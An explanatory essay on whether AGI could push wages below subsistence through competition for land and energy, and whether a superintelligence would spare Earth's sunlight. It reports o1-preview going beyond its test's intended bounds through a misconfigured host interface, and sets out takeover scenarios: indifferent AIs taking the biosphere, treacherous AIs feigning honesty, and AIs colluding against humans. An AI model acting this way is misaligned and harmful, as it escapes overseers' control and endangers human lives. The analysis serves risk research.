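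The top of that range is what the machine produces in the hour that the person saves it. Adding more machines does not change this figure, because an hour of machine time still yields 100 designs. But the amount of food or land that 100 designs will buy can fall a long way. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough to eat. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.)

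### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at everything but argues that most people could still have good jobs. The supply of computing power, which AI needs and people do not, is always finite, and its owners will use it where it is worth most.

In Smith's example, one unit of computing can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same computing could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would forgo $1,000 of value, so the human doctor keeps the job. Smith thinks the pay could also be very good. If average income reached $10 million a year, rich people would happily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 to see a doctor.

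This result depends on computing staying expensive. To match the doctor's $200 appointment, the AI needs a fifth of a unit of computing, which could earn $400 in engineering. If companies add so much computing that another unit earns only $500, the same appointment costs $100 of computing, and the doctor cannot charge more than that.

Smith answers this objection by arguing that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society has more to spend on AI's most valuable uses, so the value of computing keeps rising without limit. That may happen, but it depends on demand, and comparative advantage does not guarantee it. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down when AI is very capable.

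### What happened to horses

Smith makes an exception for resources that people and machines both need, and his example is the horse. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them. Although feed was getting cheaper, stabling and looking after horses took urban land and human time that had become more valuable in other uses.

The haircut example leaves out this danger because it assumes that both workers already exist. Suppose instead that the person and the machine need the same amount of energy, and that energy is all that limits the number of machines. The energy that supports a person who gives two haircuts an hour could then support a machine that gives 20. The machine's owner can outbid the person for that energy even if the machine does nothing but cut hair.

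Smith worries that AI could become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until people cannot afford fuel, manufactured goods or food. As smaller precedents, he mentions that farm businesses use most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves local households short, and that growing cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

He is not sure that energy will ever be the main limit, because turning it into computing is so expensive. He cites Rock's law, under which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This is weak evidence, since newer factories also produce far more computing. Today's market is better evidence, because AI hardware costs about eleven times as much per year as its electricity, and memory makers cannot keep up with demand.

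If machines built more machines, solar electricity might limit the economy's growth far more than chips would, according to Binder's calculations. Smith's argument that wages would be protected does not hold in that situation. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for some limit on data centres, so that they never take too much of the land and energy that people need.

### The cost of replacing a worker

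In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and the supply of computing grows without limit. Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes "bottleneck" work that growth cannot continue without, such as producing food and energy, from "supplementary" work that need not increase for growth to continue, such as hospitality or crafts. In the model, computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them.

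In the simplest version, all work is bottleneck work and all workers have the same skills. Let α be the amount of computing needed to do one person's job. Employing a person is then as good as having α more units of computing, so total output is

Y = A(Q + αH)

Q is the amount of computing, H is the number of workers and A is the output of one more unit of computing. The wage is what one more worker adds:

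wage = A × α

People in supplementary jobs that computers have not taken over earn less than this, because employers would otherwise automate those jobs too.

If computing is the limit on automation, A falls as computing grows, then settles above zero. Smith and Restrepo disagree on a central point, since Smith expects the value of computing to rise forever. In Restrepo's model, wages level off while output keeps growing, so workers' share of income approaches zero. If computers also do scientific research, Restrepo's equations imply that new technology keeps raising wages, though more slowly than output.

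He also finds that total wages would never be lower than before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market could not leave them with less. But the zone would need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if AI companies compete for these. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add in *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, that his results hold only if AI replaces materials, space and energy as well as labour. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured".

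Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of energy and land, and that the combined total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise. That increase would not necessarily benefit someone who owns no land.

A rough calculation shows how the limit on wages could change. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. At the low end, ten H100s running at their rated speed could match one person. Renting them at $2.40 an hour each costs $24 an hour. They draw about 10 kilowatts, so electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour accounts for 60 cents of that. A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day runs on an average of 116 watts, and the last row is for a hypothetical machine that needs no more than that.

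| Assumption | Hardware and other costs | Electricity | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's prices | $23.40 | $0.60 | $24.00 |
| Hardware 10 times cheaper | $2.34 | $0.60 | $2.94 |
| Hardware 100 times cheaper | $0.23 | $0.60 | $0.83 |
| Same, with electricity 10 times dearer | $0.23 | $6.00 | $6.23 |
| Hardware 100 times cheaper, machine uses 116 watts | $0.23 | $0.01 | $0.24 |

At the high estimate for the brain, every cost would be 100 times larger except the electricity in the last row, which the 116-watt assumption fixes. The highest possible wage could therefore be as much as $2,400 an hour at present and about $23 in the last row. The direction of change is more reliable than the amounts. Expensive electricity raises the highest possible wage because it makes the machine more expensive to run, but it also raises the price of much of what the worker buys. Once the machine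 is as efficient as a human body, more expensive electricity hardly raises the wage, and at the low estimate for the brain, eight hours' work earns less than $2.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how firms combine people and AI, has a similar pattern in one example. Specialists earn 4.15 units without AI, 2.90 with the most basic AGI and 0.27 with superintelligence. Coordinators' wages fall from 2.41 to 0.25, which is what they could earn outside these firms.

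### Wheat or solar panels on one hectare

Land matters so much to wages because crops turn very little sunlight into food. A hectare of good farmland that grows eight tonnes of wheat a year, at 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram, produces about 32 megawatt-hours of food energy. That would feed 31 people for a year if they ate nothing else and wasted nothing.

The same hectare could hold about 590 kilowatts of solar panels at the density Newkirk and colleagues assume. The panels might generate 1,000 megawatt-hours a year on ordinary farmland, enough for about 980 machines that each use 116 watts. The hectare can therefore support over 30 times as many machines as people, even if a machine and a person need the same energy.

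The most rent each use of the land could pay is its revenue minus its other costs. This estimate assumes wheat sells for $220 a tonne and costs $1,300 a hectare to grow. Solar panels bought at S&P Global's price and financed over 25 years at 7% interest cost about $62,800 per hectare each year, including $10 per kilowatt for maintenance.

| Use of one hectare | Yearly revenue | Yearly costs before rent | Highest rent |
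|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat at $220 a tonne | $1,760 | $1,300 | $460 |
| Solar at $60 per megawatt-hour | $60,000 | $62,800 | None |
| Solar at $70 per megawatt-hour | $70,000 | $62,800 | $7,200 |
| Solar at $100 per megawatt-hour | $100,000 | $62,800 | $37,200 |
| Solar at $60, with panels at half price | $60,000 | $34,400 | $25,600 |

Solar developers can outbid wheat farmers for land once electricity sells for more than about $63. At $100, a farmer who matched the solar rent would need to charge about $4,800 a tonne for wheat, 22 times the original price. A year's supply for one person would cost about $1,240, more than the annual income of someone who lives on $3 a day.

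Such prices could not last while other land was available. Developers would build in deserts, and the extra electricity would bring the price down. At the density of the 100 MW desert design, the Sahara's nine million square kilometres could supply about 94,000 GW, or 1,700 times what data centres used in 2025. If demand from data centres grew by 15% a year, it would take about 50 years to reach that level. Solar farms may displace crops much sooner near cities and power lines, but a worldwide shortage of farmland is a distant prospect.

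If the deserts filled up and land became the only scarce input, the efficiency of machines would largely decide whether people could afford food. The land that grows one person's food for a day could instead generate 88 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Someone who does the work of ten H100s for eight hours saves 80 kilowatt-hours, so the day's wage would almost cover the land. If a machine could do the same work on 116 watts, the worker would save only 0.9 kilowatt-hours, and the wage would pay for about 1% of the land. Inefficient chips would therefore protect people better, but the 207-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues consider possible for conventional chips would be more than enough to remove that protection.

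Barnett uses a standard production function to make the case that fixed resources can push wages down:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour, including AI workers, K is capital such as factories, W is land and A is the level of technology. Suppose c is 0.1, and labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold while land stays fixed. Output grows 500-fold and wages halve. If technology then doubles, wages return to where they started, but land rents are 1,000 times higher. Workers can buy as many manufactured goods as before but only a thousandth as much land.

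Barnett thinks that better technology could keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because invention has physical limits. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses, since the production function doesn't predict when wages would fall. They also cover only wages, and he expects that people could live well on other income.

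### Energy as a common measure of value

Energy might replace other resources besides farmland. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), the ecologist Salvador Pueyo argues that extremely advanced technology could turn many shortages into a single shortage of energy. With enough energy, machines could recover minerals that people have scattered through the environment, or make substitutes for scarce plants and animals. Energy could become a "common numeraire", a unit for comparing the cost of everything else.

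If factories made food from electricity, food would compete with computing for it. People today eat about one terawatt of food energy in total, a twentieth of the world's energy use. At 20% efficiency, the hectare of solar panels would feed nearly 200 people instead of 31. The conflict over land would ease, but food would cost as much as the electricity used to make it. A year's food for one person would take about five megawatt-hours, which costs around $300 at $60 per megawatt-hour and $5,000 at $1,000.

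Pueyo doubts that a booming economy would protect people from such prices. If growth came mostly from online services while food remained scarce, even a large income by today's standards might buy very little food. He thinks some people could keep their jobs because human bodies are made of common elements, while machines need rare ones. Employers could still drive wages down to the minimum people need to survive and work.

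He does not think owning companies would save people either. In his thought experiment, governments leave markets alone and AI runs the firms. Companies that keep their profits grow faster than those that pay dividends, and eventually replace them. Any payment to humans would be "parasitic", since they would no longer contribute anything.

This outcome depends on owners losing control of their companies. Shareholders today can replace managers who refuse to pay them, and a slower-growing firm can survive if the law protects it. Pueyo deliberately assumed almost no political limits on firms, so his scenario works better as a warning about weak ownership rights than as a forecast.

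### Living on capital instead of wages

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, agree that full automation would make wages collapse, but expect most people to become much richer, living on investments, rent and government payments instead. They published the essay on the website of their company, Mechanize, which is trying to bring about full automation and so has an interest in the optimistic view.

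They compare humanity's future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. That would be ample at today's prices, but less so if food and land became 20 times as expensive.

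The argument depends on people acquiring assets before their wages disappear, and on courts continuing to enforce their claims. Barnett and colleagues admit that people with almost no capital could starve, but consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies, who are a minority of the world's population.

What people own also matters. At the wheat yield assumed above, about 320 square metres of farmland would feed one person however high rents rose, while a fixed income in dollars might not. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives a formula for how much of a fixed resource, such as land, each person can use:

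share of use = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of ownership

Purchasing power here means the money people have left after buying machine-made goods, not counting income from land. People spend a fraction δ of their remaining money, including income from land, on the use of land. If δ is one half, someone with an average share of the land and almost no other income can still use half as much land as the average person. Someone with no land and almost no other income can use almost none.

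The model leaves out machines that need land themselves, so it probably understates the danger to people without land. Song used AI tools extensively for the derivations and says the proofs still need a final manual check.

### Reserving food and energy for people

Governments could tax the owners of AI or set aside land and energy for human use. Smith expects most governments to do so if lives are at stake. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing out what it earns.

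Growing enough wheat for 8.2 billion people to survive would take about 2.6 million square kilometres at the yield above, less than 3% of Earth's habitable land. Present diets use much more land, mainly because of livestock.

A government could provide this support as money or food. Song finds that, for the same cost, money leaves people at least as well off because they can choose what to buy, while providing food directly is the cheapest way to guarantee everyone a minimum amount. Providing food also has an advantage when prices are volatile, because a bread ration does not shrink when wheat becomes more expensive.

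Both policies assume that governments will remain willing and able to act. Barnett and colleagues are encouraged that social spending in rich countries has risen from less than 10% of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% today. But governments built those programmes while they depended on workers to produce goods, pay taxes and fight wars. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, which would make redistribution more necessary and harder to achieve.

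Competition between countries could also weaken such protection. A country that kept half its energy for its citizens might fall behind rivals that gave all of theirs to machines. If basic needs took only a few percent of a country's energy, the disadvantage of protecting them would be small enough for most countries to accept.

### Whether supply could keep up

Machines might also expand the supply of energy faster than they use it. Electricity would then become cheaper, and people could afford more of it even on low wages. This assumes that demand for computing eventually slows. Near some data centres, electricity has already become more expensive for a time.

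In Song's model, automation that makes goods cheaper raises land rents if it reduces the total resources that go into machine-made goods, because people spend part of the savings competing for land. Suppose an economy has 100 units of resources, uses 40 of them for machine-made goods, and values land as much as everything else that remains. Total rent is then 60 units. If automation cuts the 40 to 10, rent rises to 90. If goods become so cheap that people buy far more of them and use 70 units, rent falls to 30.

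New supply cannot keep up forever if demand continues to grow at 15% a year, because the sunlight that reaches Earth is limited. Energy from space could postpone a shortage further if the machines' owners, or the machines themselves, continued to respect human property.

Supply also has to grow in time. A solar plant usually takes more than a year to develop, and people who cannot afford food cannot wait that long. Governments would need food reserves or emergency payments even if new power plants eventually brought prices down.

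## Whether an advanced AI would leave Earth its sunlight

Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that could collect the rest in space would lose very little by leaving Earth its sunlight. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with no interest in humans would leave them alone. In 2024 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that an AI indifferent to humans would have no reason to give up even that small amount.

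### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical cloud of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described the idea in 1960. Each collector follows its own orbit, so the swarm doesn't need the enormous strength that a solid shell would.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) finds that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send probes to every galaxy within reach. It describes how a civilisation might collect that energy by turning Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors at roughly the planet's present distance from the Sun. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. If half of Mercury's mass went into collectors, each square metre could weigh 3.9 kilograms, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Thin mirrors on a light frame would need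 less mass.

The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Their power lifts rock into space, factories turn it into collectors, and the collectors beam energy back to lift more rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight arrives as useful power, a tenth of that power lifts material, half of the material becomes collectors, and each batch takes five years to process.

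Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of collectors delivers 3 GW, of which 0.3 GW goes into lifting. Escaping Mercury takes 9 megajoules per kilogram, so the machines can launch 33 kilograms a second. That comes to 5.3 million tonnes in five years, enough for about 670 square kilometres of collectors. If the swarm grew 670-fold every five years, it would more than cover the sphere after six rounds.

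This estimate is slightly too fast, because material launched late in one round would not be ready for the next. With that delay included, dismantling Mercury would take about 36 years on the same figures. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own simulation, it takes 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The final collectors would start working up to five years later.

Growing from one square kilometre to the full sphere takes about 55 doublings. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) gives a similar figure of about 50 from the first self-copying factory to a civilisation that uses roughly 1% of the Sun's output. The total time depends almost entirely on how fast the industry doubles. The 55 doublings would take 132 years at the 2.4-year doubling time of the earlier solar example, but less than two and a half years at the 16 days Binder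 calculated for thin plastic panels.

Nobody has built a factory that copies itself, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume full automation. Collectors would also have to follow orbits at many different angles to catch light in every direction, and Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) notes that only a limited number of belts of collectors can fit without crossing. A real swarm might therefore miss much of the light, and some of it would reach Earth by accident.

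A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not shade the planet. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) favours making the collectors on Mars because its surface is easier to work on. It also calculates that a collector at Mars's distance from the Sun would need over 23 times the area of one at Mercury's, although the planets' average distances imply about 15. By either figure, a builder short of material would prefer to place the collectors close to the Sun. A complete swarm beyond Earth would also be dangerous because its warm collectors would surround the planet. If they gave off heat equally on both sides, Earth could absorb more infrared from them than it now absorbs in sunlight.

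### Why an indifferent AI would not pay

Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. He would send it only if the money achieved something he wanted. Similarly, an AI that captured all the Sun's light except Earth's share would have slightly less energy for its own purposes, and it would accept that loss only if it cared about something on Earth.

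Critics pointed out that Arnault does give money away. Yudkowsky answered that the comparison concerns only spending on goals a person does not share. He also said he was refuting only the claim that the solar system's size makes a superintelligence safe. If engineers could make an AI care about people, that size would hardly matter, because keeping everyone alive takes only about 800 GW, a tiny part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

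The argument also depends on there being at least one AI that wants nearly all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects companies to build such systems because persistence is profitable. His example of persistence is OpenAI's o1-preview. In a 2024 security test, the software it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control interface on the host machine, started a new copy of the software and had it print the answer. He adds that even an AI satisfied with a modest result might build a successor that wanted more.

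The test is good evidence that training can make an AI persist within a task, but much weaker evidence that it can make an AI seek unlimited energy. Programs trained only to win at board games often play carelessly once they are far ahead, because a bigger win earns them nothing. An AI with a goal it could fully achieve might similarly stop seeking energy once it had achieved that goal. Yudkowsky answers that an AI with many goals probably has at least one that a little more energy would always help it pursue.

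Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extends the argument to plants and animals, which contain energy and useful atoms that an indifferent AI could take as well as sunlight. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere would yield about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day. Over all of Earth's land, that is roughly 2.6 × 10^22 joules. This equals 40 years of present human energy use, but the Sun gives off as much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

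Soares also thinks an AI might kill people for a reason unrelated to energy. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another, and killing them might be easier than guarding against a rival.

### The size of the hole

Yudkowsky's figure is correct for the light that strikes Earth. With distances in kilometres, it is

6,371² / (4 × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

However, the hole in the swarm has to be much wider than this suggests, because the Sun is a disc 1.4 million kilometres across. Earth gets full daylight only if nothing covers any part of that disc. The light on its way to Earth fills a cone that is as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. At Mercury's distance, 38.7% of the way along, the cone's radius is

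0.613 × 696,000 + 0.387 × 6,371 ≈ 429,000 kilometres

A hole of that radius takes up 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere, 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. Most of the light through it misses Earth. An AI willing to build more collectors near Earth's orbit could catch most of that light and bring the loss back down towards 4.5 × 10^-10.

The hole also has to follow Earth around the Sun once a year, while collectors at Mercury's distance complete an orbit every 88 days. Each collector would take up to six and a half hours to cross the cone and could turn edge-on to the Sun during that time.

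A simpler design would leave a ring of the sphere permanently empty along the plane of Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point, the ring would take up about 0.004% of the sphere. Allowing for the Sun's real width raises this to 0.7%. The table converts each loss into a share of Arnault's fortune.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for eight billion people | 2 × 10^-15 | Less than a tenth of a cent |
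| The light that strikes Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 | $77 |
| A moving hole at Mercury's distance, with no collectors behind it | 1.4 × 10^-5 | $2.3 million |
| A permanent ring at Mercury's distance | 7 × 10^-3 | $1.3 billion |

To stay habitable, Earth would need both its sunlight and protection from the swarm's waste heat. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the swarm would turn two thirds of the energy it catches into waste heat. If the collectors radiated this heat evenly in all directions, the infrared reaching Earth would add to its normal sunlight and warm the planet by about 50°C, according to the waste-heat formula used earlier. The AI would have to aim its heat elsewhere or put a filter near Earth that reflected infrared and let sunlight through. A filter with ten times the area of Earth's disc and the same mass per square metre as the collectors would use about 1.5 × 10^-8 of Mercury's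 mass.

The same heat might keep Earth from freezing even if the AI left no hole. But plants cannot grow on infrared, so people would still lose their crops.

### Whether people could buy their sunlight

People might hope to pay the AI for the light. At 20% efficiency, the sunlight that Earth intercepts would generate about 3 × 10^14 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would be worth more than 160 times the world's present annual economic output. Electricity would be far cheaper once a swarm of solar collectors existed, so people might in principle be able to afford the light, but they would still need something to sell to the AI.

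Yudkowsky compares hoping that an advanced AI would leave Earth its sunlight to trying to get $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault for a single biscuit. Arnault would pay only if he wanted the biscuit and could not buy one for less elsewhere. An AI that could make everything people make, but with less energy, would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading for what people made with it. Comparative advantage does not prevent this, just as it did not protect horses when machines replaced them.

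People could avoid part of this problem by making an agreement earlier, while the AI still needed their help. They could offer it resources or legal rights in return for a promise to spare Earth. But once people could no longer enforce the promise, the AI would keep it only if it valued keeping its word or feared some other penalty. Soares adds that people would have to tell an honest AI from a treacherous one in advance, and the treacherous one would have a strong reason to appear honest.

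*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* defends an idea that Rolf Nelson posted to a mailing list in 2007. An AI cannot rule out that it is in a simulation whose makers plan to reward it for sparing the humans who built it. If the reward were worth as much to the AI as the whole Sun, a one-in-two-billion chance of receiving it would justify leaving Earth its sunlight.

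Soares objects that someone must prefer spending resources on human survival to every other use of them. An AI could also imagine simulators who reward quite different behaviour. Sparing humans would take few resources, which makes the proposal more plausible than it first sounds, but it depends on how the AI reasons about uncertainty, which nobody can predict with confidence.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

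A more direct hope is that the AI would care about people a little. Let c be the cost of sparing Earth, as a share of everything the AI could otherwise achieve, and let B be the value it places on sparing Earth, measured on the same scale. The AI leaves the light alone if

B > c

Astronomy and engineering determine the cost, c, but B depends on the AI's goals and can't be calculated from facts about sunlight. If B is zero, Yudkowsky is right no matter how small the cost is. If B is a millionth, the AI would give up the light that strikes Earth but would not leave the wider hole that has no collectors behind it.

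Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on giving AI the goals its makers intend, thinks a small positive B is quite likely. He estimates that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of total resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of the world's present output is about $100 a year. Human societies spend far more than that on protecting wildlife and on many other causes that matter only slightly to most people. Christiano argues that minds with complex preferences will often include some concern for weaker creatures, and that evolution or training would be unlikely to remove a concern that takes so few resources to act on. AI systems also learn from human writing, and their makers reward them for appearing kind.

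Soares accepts that a trillionth of the AI's resources could give people a good life if used in the right way, but he doubts that the AI would use them that way. It might satisfy people's passing wishes until they ruined themselves, or replace people with creatures it found easier to please. He also questions whether humans are a good precedent, because people who help weaker creatures tend to reshape them to suit human tastes.

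Christiano replies that being kind ordinarily includes asking those you mean to help, and that people would object to being killed. This argument seems enough to rule out near-certainty that everyone would die, but it does not show that people would be safe, since humans are the only example of an intelligent species and have a mixed record with other animals. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

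An AI with very weak concern for people might protect them but not the planet. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that an AI could keep people in shelters while it destroyed the biosphere. It might also scan their brains and run the minds on computers, perhaps using a trillionth of its resources. Preserving Earth would take more, though probably still under a billionth. That estimate counts everything the AI might eventually reach, including other galaxies. As a share of a single star's resources, several of the designs in the table would take far more than a billionth.

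### Several AIs at once

If no single AI were in control, each might restrain the others. One that cared about people could pay for their sunlight, and all of them might prefer keeping existing laws to fighting a war. A market governed by law would then protect people for as long as the AIs found that market useful, though the risks to wages and food described earlier would remain.

The protection has two weaknesses. The AIs could agree to stop supporting people, since by then they would produce everything and would have more to share if they did. They could also fail to agree to keep the hole open. Every AI that can launch collectors would have to keep them out of the hole, and a single one that didn't could put Earth in shadow. AIs that wanted to save Earth would have to defend the hole as well as give up the sunlight that passes through it.

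Competition could also remove an AI's slight concern for people over time. If AIs that devoted no resources to people grew faster and built more copies of themselves, their goals would spread. Leaving Earth its sunlight would give up too little energy to affect this competition much, but avoiding harm to Earth during rapid growth could mean giving up much more.

### While the swarm is being built

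The tiny shares in the table apply to a finished swarm. At the start, Earth would have nearly all the working factories, power plants and computers, and the first square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury would supply only 3 GW, less than a sixth of AI's average power use in 2025. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the swarm would take 13 to 19 years to collect as much sunlight as Earth intercepts. For most of that time, Earth's energy and materials could help an AI grow substantially faster.

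Christiano thinks that industrial growth on Earth is a more plausible danger than a shortage of sunlight. If the industry ran on fusion or another source of new heat, eight doublings of present energy use would be enough to warm the planet by about 3°C, and this could happen before the swarm cast a noticeable shadow. Under the Mercury plan's assumptions, the area covered by collectors would double every eight and a half months in steady growth, so they would cover only about 5% of the sphere three years before they covered all of it.

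The AI could avoid the damage by expanding more slowly or by moving its industry off Earth first. Redwood Research expects that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. How much the delay matters depends on whether the AI has a rival:

| Situation | Loss from a one-month delay |
|---|---|
| No rival, with five billion years of sunlight ahead | 2 × 10^-11 of the total |
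| Rival doubling every eight and a half months | 8% of its size relative to the rival |
| Rival doubling every 16 days | 73% of its size relative to the rival |

An AI with no rival would lose less by waiting a month than by leaving Earth its sunlight. In a close race, a month's delay could decide who controlled the solar system, and slight concern for people would be far too weak to justify it. Agreements that prevent a race could therefore protect people even without changing the AIs' goals. An AI might also refuse to wait because it is impatient, although Redwood Research points out that impatience would make it more willing to accept a deal with humans.

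Assuming a hostile AI has already taken over, Redwood Research estimates a chance of around 70% that it would care slightly about humans and that this would be enough to spare them. After also allowing for stronger concern, it gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion would cause human extinction. Including the takeover itself and other causes raises the chance of extinction to about 25%, and the expected share of people killed to half. The author calls these figures low-effort guesses. One reader accepted the reasoning but put the chance that the AI would care even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%.

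Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disputes the idea that people would die as a by-product of construction. He expects them to fight back unless the AI disarmed them almost instantly, so he thinks either relatively few would die or everyone would. If he is right, an AI that cared slightly about people would have to weigh the losses and effort of a war as well as the energy it would give up by leaving them sunlight.
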